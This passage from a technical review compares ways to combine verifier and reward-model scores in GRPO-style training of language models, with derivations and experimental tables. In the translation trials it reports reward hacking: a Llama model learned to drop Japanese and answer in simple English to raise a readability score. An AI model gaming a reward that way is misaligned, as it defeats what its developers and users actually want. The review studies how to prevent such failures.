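At equal weights, normalizing each score separately corrects the sign of the update for two of the four answers. The update now raises the probability of B and lowers that of D, but it still lowers the probability of A, which is correct, and raises that of C, which is wrong. The signs for A and C also become correct when the reward model's weight falls below about 0.745, since $0.745 \times 1.34 = 1$. At a weight of 0.5, the update raises the probability of both correct answers and lowers that of both wrong ones.

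Writing $a_i$ in terms of the raw scores explains why equal weights fall short:

$$a_i = \frac{w_v}{\sigma_v}(v_i - \bar v) + \frac{w_r}{\sigma_r}(s_i - \bar s).$$

This is still a weighted sum, but its weights are $w_v/\sigma_v$ and $w_r/\sigma_r$, which the algorithm works out afresh for every group. A pass is therefore worth

$$\frac{w_v}{w_r}\cdot\frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma_v}$$

reward-model points. In the example, with equal weights, that is $2.24/0.5$, or about 4.5 points. B trails C by four points on the reward model, so B comes out ahead. A trails C by six points, so A falls behind. Halving the reward model's weight doubles the value of a pass to about nine points, which is more than any gap in the group.

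With raw scores, no fixed ratio of weights protects correct answers in every group. With standardized scores, one does. If two rollouts are $g$ points apart, they alone contribute at least $g^2/2$ to the group's sum of squared deviations, so $g$ can't exceed $\sigma_r\sqrt{2G}$. A pass is worth at least $2\sigma_r w_v/w_r$ points, because the verifier's standard deviation never exceeds 0.5. Every correct answer therefore has a higher advantage than every wrong one whenever

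$$\frac{w_r}{w_v} < \sqrt{\frac{2}{G}}.$$

The limit is 0.71 for groups of four, 0.5 for groups of eight, 0.35 for groups of 16 and 0.18 for groups of 64. A developer who uses large groups must therefore keep the reward model's weight small to get the guarantee, though a larger weight would work for most groups.

The guarantee covers only the order of the advantages, so a correct answer can still get a negative one. If seven of eight rollouts pass, each pass has a standardized verifier score of only +0.38. With a reward-model weight of 0.5, a pass whose standardized reward-model score is below −0.76 gets a negative advantage. The update then makes that correct answer less likely because the other correct answers are better written, which may be what the developer wants.

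### Equal correlations and freedom from scale

Ichihara and colleagues describe the same change through correlations. Under sum-then-normalize, their Theorem 1 ties a score's correlation with the advantage to its standard deviation. Their Theorem 2 gives the corresponding result for MO-GRPO:

$$\operatorname{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{1 + Z_i}{\sqrt{K + Y}}.$$

Here $Z_i$ is the sum of the correlations between score $i$ and each of the other scores, and $Y$ is the sum of the correlations over all ordered pairs of different scores. The result follows because each standardized score has a variance of 1, so its covariance with the sum of all the standardized scores is $1 + Z_i$, and the variance of that sum is $K + Y$. The raw scores' standard deviations do not appear in the result. If the scores are uncorrelated, each one has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage.

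For a verifier and a reward model with correlation $\rho$, the formula reduces to

$$\operatorname{Corr}(v, A) = \operatorname{Corr}(s, A) = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}.$$

The verifier's correlation is 0.71 when the two scores are uncorrelated. In the example, where $\rho$ is −0.89, it is 0.23, compared with −0.83 under sum-then-normalize. With two equally weighted scores, this correlation can never be negative, so on balance the update never favors answers the verifier scores lower, though it can still treat individual answers wrongly. Reducing the reward model's weight to 0.5 raises the correlation in the example to 0.93.

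The algorithm also doesn't depend on the units of the scores. By Proposition 1 of the same paper, replacing each score $R_i$ with $a_iR_i + b_i$, where $a_i$ is positive, leaves the standardized values the same, because the mean and standard deviation change along with the score. If every reward-model score in the example grew fivefold, the advantages would not change. The invariance holds within each group, so standardizing removes differences in a reward model's zero point or spread from one prompt to the next. It also cancels any weight applied to the raw scores, so developers have to apply weights after standardizing.

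Stretching the scale unevenly does change the advantages. Suppose the reward model had scored C at 80 instead of 8. The ranking would be unchanged, but the outlier would increase the standard deviation to 33 and squeeze the other three normalized scores together. With equal weights, the advantages would become +0.36, +0.42, +0.73 and −1.52. A's advantage would change sign even though both of its original scores stayed the same, and C would now have the largest advantage in the group.

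### The argument from lost distinctions

Liu and colleagues motivate GDPO differently. They consider a group of two rollouts, each scored by two rewards that are 0 or 1. If the rollouts' totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, even though the better rollout now satisfies both criteria. GDPO gives −1 and +1 in the first case and −2 and +2 in the second, before the batch step. (The paper prints 0.71 and 1.41 because it divides by $G-1$ in the standard deviation.) Dr. GRPO also separates the two cases, with ±0.5 and ±1. But when Liu and colleagues count the distinct sets of advantages for larger groups and more rewards, they find that Dr. GRPO produces only a few more than GRPO, while GDPO produces many more.

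One of the paper's examples doesn't work. It has three rollouts, where one reward is (1, 1, 0) and the other is (0, 0, 1), so every rollout has a total of 1. GRPO gives every rollout an advantage of zero, and according to the paper, GDPO would not. But GDPO standardizes the two rewards to non-zero values that are exact opposites, so with equal weights they also add up to zero.

The argument is also much weaker when one of the scores is continuous. Reward-model scores have many decimal places, so two totals in a group almost never coincide, and GRPO already gives almost every rollout a different advantage. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to continuous scores by proving that GRPO's advantage depends on a rollout's scores only through their total, so GRPO treats any two combinations with the same total alike. But every method that reduces the scores to a single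 number treats some combinations alike. In the running example, GDPO with equal weights treats a pass and 4.5 reward-model points as interchangeable.

One part of the argument does apply to a verifier and a reward model. GRPO scales every group to the same standard deviation, whether its scores agree or conflict. Normalizing each score separately and adding them with equal weights instead gives a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2+2\rho}$ before the batch step, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores. That is 0.46 in the example, and it would be 1.95 if the two scorers agreed as strongly as they now disagree. Groups in which the scorers contradict each other therefore contribute less to the update. For this pair of scores, a better reason to normalize separately is that otherwise the one with the larger variance can dominate the sum.

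### Groups in which every answer is wrong

If all four responses fail, the verifier's standardized scores are zero and $a_i$ is $w_r$ times the standardized reward-model score. The reward model's weight therefore still affects $a_i$, whereas it cancels under sum-then-normalize with GRPO.

GDPO's batch step can partly undo this. The table shows the effect with weights of 1 and 0.1 for a batch containing only copies of the mixed group and the all-wrong group.

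| Stage | C in the all-wrong group | A in the mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| Before the batch step | +0.13 | +0.87 |
| After, half the groups all wrong | +0.21 | +1.34 |
| After, nine in ten groups all wrong | +0.44 | +2.85 |
| After, every group all wrong | +1.34 | none in the batch |

As all-wrong groups become more common, the batch's standard deviation shrinks, so dividing by it enlarges every advantage. The correct answer A keeps an advantage about 6.5 times that of the polished wrong answer C as long as the batch contains any mixed groups, meaning groups with both a pass and a failure. Under sum-then-normalize with the same weights, C would get +1.34 and A only +0.63. Under GDPO, the weight has no effect only if the batch has no mixed groups, which may happen when the batch is small or its problems are far too hard for the policy.

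### The price of equal variance

Standardizing a score gives it the same influence whether its differences are large or trivial. Suppose the reward model had scored A to D at 4.97, 4.99, 5.03 and 5.01. The gap between A and C would be 0.06 points, which corresponds to a 51.5% chance that a person prefers C. The original gap of six points corresponds to 99.8%. Both sets of scores have the same standardized values, so at equal weights C gets an advantage of +0.34 and A gets −0.34 either way. Adding the raw scores would work well here, because differences of a few hundredths could not outweigh a correct answer. The problem with standardizing is likely to grow late in training if the policy begins to produce nearly identical responses, since the remaining differences between their scores may be mostly noise.

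The verifier's scores also become more influential when they hardly vary. A rare pass gets the same large push as when the verifier is the only scorer: +2.65 for one pass among eight rollouts and +7.94 for one among 64. If it were added to raw reward-model scores instead, it would have a small effective weight. The larger push helps if the pass reflects a sound solution that the policy seldom finds, but it also magnifies lucky guesses. Similarly, if the verifier wrongly rejects one of eight correct responses, that response receives −2.65. A rare rollout that breaks a rule nearly all the others satisfy, such as a required format, also gets a large negative push. Some later methods lower the weight of a score as it approaches its maximum.

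Giving every score equal variance also counts overlapping scores more than once. If a developer added a second reward model that agreed exactly with the first, the reward model's weight would effectively double. The advantages in the example would go from −0.34, +0.55, +0.34 and −0.55 to −1.68, +0.11, +1.68 and −0.11. By Theorem 2, if the verifier is uncorrelated with two identical reward models, its correlation with the advantage is 0.45, while each reward model's is 0.89. Partial overlap is common in real scores. For instance, a program that passes its unit tests must have run without crashing, so separate rewards for running and passing partly reward the same behavior. *CorrGRPO* describes another method from 2026, RDPO, which removes correlations between the scores before adding them.

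### Trials with translation and instruction following

Ichihara and colleagues began with a small simulation in which an agent repeatedly chose among 50 options and received three noisy rewards. The noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. The expected value of every reward depended on the same quality of the chosen option, so the least noisy reward nearly revealed the best choice. Over five random seeds, GRPO and Dr. GRPO improved the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three. The simulation illustrates the problem clearly because, when the rewards are summed, noise in the least informative one hides the most informative one.

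The main experiment trained three language models of about three billion parameters to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The rewards were BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a reference, and jReadability, a formula for how easy a Japanese text is to read. GPT-4o-mini then compared the trained models' outputs with those of the untrained model to produce a win rate, which was not used in training. Each cell below gives BLEURT, jReadability and the win rate.

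| Method | Sarashina | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.66 / 0.70 / 50.0% | 0.67 / 0.66 / 50.0% | 0.65 / 0.67 / 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.62 / 0.86 / 66.0% | 0.65 / 0.74 / 53.0% | 0.60 / 0.90 / 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.67 / 0.73 / 68.4% | 0.67 / 0.66 / 69.6% | 0.63 / 0.77 / 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.69 / 0.76 / 76.8% | 0.67 / 0.67 / 88.8% | 0.66 / 0.69 / 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability and lowered translation quality in all three models. The most extreme case was the Llama model, which learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese altogether. For one passage about technology and working from home, it answered with a simple English paraphrase, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT. The MO-GRPO model's Japanese translation scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 on BLEURT. When the two scores are added, the English answer gets a much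 higher total, because its readability score is 0.59 higher and its BLEURT score is only 0.12 lower.

The same failure occurred in English-to-Chinese translation, which used a different readability score. After GRPO training, 68.7% of the Llama model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% after MO-GRPO training. With Dr. GRPO the figure was 70.7%, although it had done less damage than GRPO in Japanese. This may be because the Japanese readability score runs from 0 to 1, which makes Dr. GRPO's advantages small and its training slow, while the Chinese score has a standard deviation of one or more.

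Two further tests suggest that developers can avoid this failure without normalizing each group. In one, Ichihara and colleagues kept the Chinese task but heavily penalized any output in another language. Such outputs then fell to about 1% with every method, and the win rates were close, at 71.5% for GRPO and 74.0% for MO-GRPO. In the other, they estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older data, and used those values throughout training. This also prevented the reward hacking and did only slightly worse than MO-GRPO. They conclude that having a reasonable scale matters more than computing it for each group. A fixed scale would also avoid inflating trivial differences, but it requires a pass over the data in advance and may fit some kinds of text poorly. In their test set, the average readability and its spread varied considerably between news, literature and social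 media.

The win rates need some caution because a language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged all the comparisons. For Qwen, MO-GRPO left BLEURT unchanged and raised readability by only 0.01, yet its outputs won 88.8% of comparisons. Dr. GRPO had almost the same two scores and won 69.6%. The two training rewards therefore did not measure what GPT-4o-mini preferred in the MO-GRPO outputs.

Only one of their experiments used a reward model trained on human preferences. It paired RM-Mistral-7B, which tends to score long responses higher, with a reward for staying close to the length of a reference answer.

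| Method | Qwen: reward model | Qwen: length | Llama: reward model | Llama: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.55 | 0.42 | 5.26 | 0.42 |
| GRPO | 5.81 | 0.36 | 5.56 | 0.37 |
| Dr. GRPO | 6.24 | 0.34 | 5.90 | 0.34 |
| MO-GRPO | 5.51 | 0.44 | 5.28 | 0.42 |

GRPO and Dr. GRPO raised the reward model's score but worsened the length score, as expected given the reward model's larger variance. MO-GRPO hardly changed either score. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when two rewards conflict, but the two standardized scores may simply have canceled, leaving small advantages and little for the policy to learn. The result shows that MO-GRPO protected the length score, but not that it can improve responses when a reward model conflicts with a second score.

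### Trials with rule-based rewards

Liu and colleagues computed every reward in their experiments with rules, not a reward model. They first trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models to call external tools. One reward was 1 if the output had the required structure and 0 otherwise. The other ranged from −3 to 3, depending on how well the names and parameters of the calls matched the correct ones. Training ran for 100 steps, with four rollouts per question. The table gives averages over five runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use.

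| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

With the three-billion-parameter model the advantage of GDPO was smaller. Accuracy rose from 39.20% to 40.87% and correct format from 81.64% to 82.23%.

Removing the standard deviation changes how much each group counts, even though it leaves each score's correlation with the advantage within a group unchanged. In a group where only the format varies, Dr. GRPO's advantages are at most 0.75 with four rollouts. In a group where the correctness score varies over its full range, they can reach 4.5. GRPO scales both kinds of group to the same standard deviation, so it keeps a usable signal about format. This is probably why GRPO learned the format and Dr. GRPO scored 0% in the table, though Liu and colleagues did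 not test this explanation.

For mathematics, they combined a correctness check with a reward for staying within 4,000 tokens. They trained three models for 500 steps with 16 rollouts per problem and tested them on five benchmarks. The results on AIME 2024, the hardest of the five, were as follows.

| Model | Accuracy: before, GRPO, GDPO | Over the length limit: before, GRPO, GDPO |
|---|---|---|
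| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 23.1%, 29.4% | 91.5%, 10.8%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 50.2%, 53.1% | 85.6%, 2.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 54.6%, 56.9% | 71.3%, 2.5%, 0.1% |

GDPO was more accurate than GRPO with every model, but no model was more accurate than before training. The length reward lowered accuracy under both methods, but less under GDPO. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each one counts for 3.3 percentage points, which is more than the gap between the methods for the two larger models.

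Across all five benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten of the 15 comparisons, less accurate in four, and tied in one. It produced fewer overlong responses in all 15. The smallest model benefited most from GDPO. Its correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps with GRPO but kept rising with GDPO.

The coding runs used DeepSeek-R1-7B with one reward for the share of tests passed and a length reward that only correct programs could earn. GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks, with similar lengths. When Liu and colleagues added a third reward for programs that ran without errors, the two methods had similar pass rates, but GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong responses on all four benchmarks. On one, the share of programs with bugs fell from 30.0% to 28.0%. The gains were modest, and none of the rewards had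 the unbounded scale that makes a reward model hard to combine with a verifier.

### Trials with continuous scores

Ye and colleagues applied GDPO to image captioning, where all three scores are continuous. They call this c-GDPO, but the algorithm is unchanged. Language and vision models rated each caption's precision (the share of its claims that are correct and refer to something a person could point to), recall (the share of a reference caption's content that it covers) and writing quality. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B using c-GDPO with equal weights, then repeated the training with sum-then-normalize. DCScore measures correctness and completeness, CaptionQA measures how useful a caption is for answering questions about the image, and CapArena compares captions in pairs.

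| Training | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 |
| Sum-then-normalize | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 |
| Per-source normalization | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 |

The effect is much larger than in Liu and colleagues' experiments, and training on the plain sum made the model worse. Ye and colleagues attribute this to lost distinctions between combinations of scores, but one score dominating the others would explain it at least as well. The captions were about a quarter shorter than the untrained model's, and something similar happened when the researchers kept c-GDPO but removed their length penalty. They suspect that in that case the model avoided mistakes by leaving things out, which would raise precision but lower recall.

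In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) combined two scores that are closer in scale to those of a verifier and a reward model, although neither measures correctness or human preference. A rollout's first reward was the share of its group that gave the same final answer, which lies between 0 and 1. Its second was self-certainty, which measures how far the model's predictions for each token are from a uniform distribution. Self-certainty depends on vocabulary size and has a much larger scale.

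In an ablation, the researchers combined the two rewards before normalizing, and accuracy fell. They also measured how much each reward contributed to the gradient for each token, and found that self-certainty contributed roughly ten times as much as the other reward. This directly supports the argument from variance in a setting where one score is bounded and the other is on a far larger scale. With separate normalization alone, however, the policy still degenerated at around step 240. The researchers had to add a penalty on a small fraction of tokens to keep it stable until training ended at step 340.

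### Changing only the denominator

CorrGRPO, released in September 2026, starts from the same concern about scale but leaves the weighted sum alone. It subtracts the mean of the total, as GRPO does, and then divides by

$$\sqrt{\sum_{k}\sum_{l}\rho_{kl}},$$

where $\rho_{kl}$ is the correlation between scores $k$ and $l$ in the group and each score's correlation with itself counts as 1. A score that does not vary contributes zero. GRPO's denominator is the same expression with covariances in place of correlations.

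All the rollouts in a group share one denominator, so CorrGRPO changes the size of a group's update but not its direction. A reward model that outweighs the verifier under GRPO therefore still outweighs it under CorrGRPO. In the running example with equal weights, the correlations sum to 0.21, whose square root is 0.46. Dividing the centered totals by 0.46 gives advantages of −5.44, −1.09, +5.44 and +1.09 for A to D. The update pushes down the probability of both correct answers almost four times as strongly as under GRPO, because the disagreement between the scores makes the denominator small.

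In a group where only one score varies, the denominator is 1 and CorrGRPO gives the same result as Dr. GRPO. In an all-wrong group, the result therefore still depends on the reward model's weight, but also on the raw scale of its scores.

The researchers tested the method on code generation, using seven rewards, each between 0 and 1, with weights from 0.05 to 0.60. The table gives the average share of problems solved at the first attempt on four benchmarks.

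| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.84% | 32.48% | 41.93% | 47.64% |
| GRPO | 25.96% | 35.59% | 43.29% | 47.28% |
| GDPO | 25.95% | 35.40% | 43.41% | 48.88% |
| CorrGRPO | 28.05% | 36.39% | 45.56% | 51.49% |

CorrGRPO had the best average at every model size. The table also provides an independent comparison of GDPO with GRPO. GDPO scored within 0.2 points of GRPO for the three smaller models and 1.6 points higher for the largest. Separate normalization may have little to correct when every reward already lies between 0 and 1.

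The source of CorrGRPO's own gains is less clear. The comparison omits Dr. GRPO, which CorrGRPO resembles more closely than it does GRPO, so removing the standard deviation might account for much of the improvement. Adding the new denominator to other training methods also produced smaller gains. At 7B, it raised the average by 1.3 points with CISPO and 0.2 points with DAPO, but lowered it by 0.7 points with GDPO.

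## Bounding the reward-model score so that correct answers stay ahead

Standardizing each score separately guarantees that correct answers stay ahead only if the reward model's weight gets smaller as groups get larger. A developer can avoid this by limiting the reward-model score itself. Suppose that a transformed score always lies in an interval of length $L$. A wrong answer can then lead a correct one by at most $w_rL$ on the reward model's side, while the verifier gives the correct answer $w_v$. Correct answers therefore stay ahead whenever

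$$w_v > w_r L.$$

Bounding the reward-model score keeps correct answers ahead of incorrect ones in groups of any size, however widely the raw scores vary. Subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation don't change the order of the totals, so correct answers also get higher advantages under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. This guarantee fails if the algorithm standardizes the bounded scores again before adding them, because a pass is then worth a different amount in each group.

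The next table applies three transformations to the running example, in which A and B are correct and C and D are wrong. Researchers developed all three for reward models alone. The sigmoid and the log-sigmoid compare each response with a reference response, whose score here is 5.

| Response | Raw score | Sigmoid | Log-sigmoid | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 2 | 0.05 | −3.05 | −2.00 |
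| B (correct) | 4 | 0.27 | −1.31 | −0.67 |
| C (wrong) | 8 | 0.95 | −0.05 | +2.00 |
| D (wrong) | 6 | 0.73 | −0.31 | +0.67 |

### A sigmoid of the centered score

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a transformation they call Preference as Reward, or PAR. The model as it was before reinforcement learning writes $M$ reference responses to the prompt, and the reward is

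$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(s - s_{\text{ref}}^{m}\big),$$

where $s$ is the response's reward-model score and $s_{\text{ref}}^m$ is the score of reference $m$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each term is the probability that a person prefers the response to that reference. Subtracting the reference score also removes the arbitrary zero point that each prompt has. The default is ten references, but a single one worked about as well.

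Fu and colleagues argue that the reward should have a limit because very large rewards make it hard for PPO's value model to learn. They also argue that it should rise quickly at first and then level off, because they found that training is safer at low scores and more prone to reward hacking at high ones. The policy starts out identical to the reference model, so its centered scores begin near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. They also compared the reward model's preference probabilities with DeepSeek-V3's judgments. The two agreed well up to a probability of about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points over the reference, and less well above that.

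The main comparison used Gemma2-2B, trained with PPO for one pass over the UltraFeedback prompts. The win rate below is the length-adjusted share of AlpacaEval 2.0 comparisons that the trained model won against the model before reinforcement learning. MT-Bench scores run from 0 to 10.

| Reward | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
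| Standardized with running mean and std. dev. | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipped to one std. dev. around running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Training on the raw score ruined the model. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, it strung together technical and aerospace words into nonsense. Standardizing the score with running statistics did no better, since that rescales the score without capping it. Clipping does cap the score, but the cap rises with the running mean, which may be why clipping failed. When Fu and colleagues continued training for a second pass, the win rate of the minimum-maximum method declined, while PAR's held steady.

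These gains shrink under GRPO, the most relevant algorithm here. With Llama3.1-8B, the win rate under the raw score fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 during training. The win rate under PAR also declined, but ended near 0.62. With Gemma2-2B, both rewards were stable. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the raw score finished slightly ahead, at 0.84 to PAR's 0.81. Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to GRPO having no value model to stabilize.

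Dividing by the group's standard deviation is probably another reason. If the reward model is the only scorer, standardizing the four PAR scores gives −1.26, −0.64, +1.26 and +0.64, close to the raw scores' −1.34, −0.45, +1.34 and +0.45. If training then lifted all four responses far above the reference, the sigmoid would squeeze their scores together near 1, but the division would stretch the remaining differences back to full size, so the reward would level off without the updates getting smaller.

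A verifier changes this in mixed groups, because the gap between pass and fail keeps the standard deviation from collapsing. PAR scores lie between 0 and 1, so equal weights are enough to keep correct answers ahead. In the example, the advantages for A to D become +0.25, +1.39, −0.25 and −1.39. A leads C only narrowly, because C's PAR score is 0.91 higher than A's, which offsets most of the one point that A earns for being correct.

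PAR removes most of the difference between scores at both ends of the scale. Improving a response from ten points below the reference to five points below it raises the reward by less than 0.01, so the policy has little incentive to improve very poor responses.

### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang and colleagues, whose 2024 paper pointed out the arbitrary zero point of each prompt, propose the logarithm of the same sigmoid:

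$$u = \log \sigma\big(s - s_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

They derive it from a definition of the goal. Call a response good if a person would prefer it to the reference. Training should then shift the original model $\pi_0$ toward responses that are likely to be good, so that

$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\; p(\text{good} \mid x, y)^{1/\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ sets how strong the shift is. A standard result gives the policy that maximizes an expected reward $u$ minus $\gamma$ times the distance from $\pi_0$. It is proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\exp(u/\gamma)$. The two expressions match if $u = \log p(\text{good} \mid x, y)$, and the Bradley-Terry model supplies that probability as $\sigma(s - s_{\text{ref}})$.

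The log-sigmoid reward is nearly linear below the reference and flattens out above it. Wang and colleagues compare two responses that people would prefer to the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With $\gamma = 1$, training on raw scores multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by about 10, while training on log-sigmoid scores multiplies it by 1.01. Few readers could tell two such responses apart, and the reward model probably can't reliably either. The reference should therefore be a response that is good but within the model's reach. Wang and colleagues used the 85th percentile of the scores of 64 sampled responses for helpfulness and a stock refusal for harmlessness.

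Researchers trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO to be helpful and harmless, using one reward model for each property, and repeated the training with different penalties on distance from the original model. Training on the sum of transformed scores improved the model more than training on the sum of raw scores at every distance. With raw scores, quality declined once the model had moved far enough from the original.

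Adding the logarithms of two probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If judgments of the two properties are independent for a given response, the sum is therefore the log-probability that the response is good on both. A response with a 90% chance of beating the reference on each property has an 81% chance of beating it on both, while a response with chances of 45% and 99% has only about a 45% chance. The two responses have the same total raw score, but the transformed sum ranks the first one higher.

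Wang and colleagues combine only reward models, but their argument can be extended to a verifier. One that never errs would assign a probability of 1 or 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so no preference score could make up for a wrong answer. Adding an ordinary 0 or 1 verdict to the log-sigmoid score gives much weaker protection. The transformed score has an upper limit, which restricts how far it can raise a wrong answer, but it has no lower limit, so a low score can still outweigh a correct verdict. In the example with equal weights, the advantages for A, B, C and D are −1.72, +0.46, +0.79 and +0.46. A is correct but has the only negative advantage, and B merely ties with D.

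### Ranks in place of magnitudes

A third approach keeps only the order of the scores. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, replace the standardized reward in GRPO with an advantage that depends on rank. If response $i$ has rank $\rho(i)$ in its group, where rank 1 is the best, then

$$A_i = 2 - \big(\rho(i) - 1\big)\frac{4}{G-1}.$$

The best response always receives +2, the worst −2, and the rest are spaced evenly in between. The argument for this is that reward models are trained on pairwise comparisons, so their rankings are more reliable than the gaps between their scores.

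Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on tasks such as summarization and chat, using eight sampled responses per prompt. GOPO raised the reward faster than GRPO. In a summarization run with the largest model, GOPO reached GRPO's final validation reward by step 100, and its responses at that point won 52% of comparisons with those of the finished GRPO model. Language-model judges also preferred GOPO's responses to GRPO's at the same step through most of training.

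Part of this speed may come from larger updates. The mean squared advantage under GRPO is 1, and under GOPO it is

$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)},$$

or 1.71 in a group of eight. Choi and colleagues prove that the random part of the gradient grows in the same proportion, which makes it about 31% larger in size. They observe that the policy also moves away from its starting point faster. A GRPO run with a higher learning rate might therefore close some of the gap.

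Ranks protect against outliers: if the reward model scored C at 80 instead of 8, no rank would change. But a gap of 0.02 points between neighbors then counts as much as a gap of six, so noise in the scores of near-identical responses produces full-size advantages. Ranks also make little sense for a pass/fail verdict, because most of the responses tie. A developer could still add the verdict to the reward model's ranks. The highest and lowest ranks differ by 4, so the verifier's weight would have to be more than four times the reward model's to keep every correct answer ahead.

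### Separate ranges for correct and wrong answers

The Qwen team at Alibaba built a reward on the same principle for its mathematics models. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, define it as

$$r = \sigma(\alpha s) + (v - 1), \qquad \alpha = 0.5.$$

The sigmoid lies between 0 and 1, so a correct answer gets a reward between 0 and 1 and a wrong answer gets one between −1 and 0. This reward is the equally weighted sum of the verdict and the sigmoid, minus a constant that cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean. In the example, A to D get rewards of 0.73, 0.88, −0.02 and −0.05. Their advantages are +0.81, +1.17, −0.96 and −1.03, so the update makes both correct answers more likely and both wrong ones less likely, and the reward-model scores determine the order within each pair.

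Unlike PAR, the formula doesn't center the score, so the advantages change if the prompt's arbitrary zero point moves, as the next table shows.

| Reward-model scores | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | +0.81 | +1.17 | −0.96 | −1.03 |
| All five points lower | +0.62 | +1.27 | −0.62 | −1.27 |
| All ten points higher | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Correct answers stay ahead in every row, but the arbitrary offset in a prompt's reward-model scores determines how much the quality of the writing counts. The reward model has the most influence when the scores lie around zero and almost none when they are high, because the sigmoid is flat there.

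Yang and colleagues trained with GRPO, including the division by the standard deviation, and sampled 32 responses per problem. They had earlier models answer each candidate problem eight times and kept those with two to five correct answers. This left 66,000 problems and made uniform groups rare, at least early in training. If the policy solves a problem a quarter of the time, all 32 responses fail with a probability of about one in 10,000. The final models did well on mathematics benchmarks, but they also included many other changes, so their scores are weak evidence about the effect of this formula.

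Yang and colleagues trained their reward model on comparisons between responses with correct and incorrect final answers. Its score is therefore closer to an estimate of correctness than to a measure of human preferences about style or helpfulness, and it should contradict the verifier less often than the reward model in the running example does.

### Stratified normalization

Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization, or HERO, sets the ranges by a different route. It is the method with which Tao and colleagues outperformed fixed weights, and they presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026. They split each group by verdict and rescale the reward-model scores separately in each part:

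$$\hat r_i = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\, q_i & \text{if } v_i = 0,\\[2pt] (1-\beta) + 2\beta\, q_i & \text{if } v_i = 1, \end{cases} \qquad q_i = \frac{s_i - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \epsilon}.$$

Here $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores among responses with the same verdict as response $i$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Wrong answers get a reward between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, and correct ones get a reward between $1-\beta$ and $1+\beta$. The two ranges don't overlap if $\alpha+\beta$ is less than 1.

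With both ranges set to 0.05, A, the correct answer with the lower reward-model score, earns 0.95, and B, the other correct answer, earns 1.05. The incorrect answers, C and D, earn 0.05 and −0.05. The advantages of A through D are then +0.90, +1.09, −0.90 and −1.09. Widening both ranges to 0.2 changes them to +0.56, +1.30, −0.56 and −1.30, so the width controls how much the reward model affects the advantages in a mixed group.

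With groups of eight and ranges of 0.05, every correct answer in a mixed group also gets a positive advantage and every wrong one a negative advantage. With ranges of 0.1, this is no longer guaranteed. If one response passes and the reward model scores one of the seven wrong answers far above the other six, that wrong answer gets an advantage of about +0.15.

Because each range runs from the lowest score to the highest, the reward model's zero point and unit have no effect. This method has the same drawback as ranks, since A and B would receive 0.95 and 1.05 even if their reward-model scores were only 0.002 points apart. In larger groups, one extreme score would also push the others close together at the opposite end of the range.

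Stratified normalization also preserves the verifier's mistakes. If the verifier rejects a correct response, the reward model can at best rank it first among the rejected responses, with a score of at most 0.05, below every response that passes. Such rejections could be common on problems with awkward answer formats, since the best rule-based verifier that Tao and colleagues examined rejected almost a third of correct responses.

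### HERO's results

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, using eight rollouts per problem and no penalty for diverging from a reference model. Reinforcement learning from the base model had been unstable, so they first fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct solutions. The reward model was AceMath-7B-RM and the verifier was math_verify. They drew three sets of 2,000 problems from OpenMathReasoning: one easy to verify, one hard to verify, and one with half of each.

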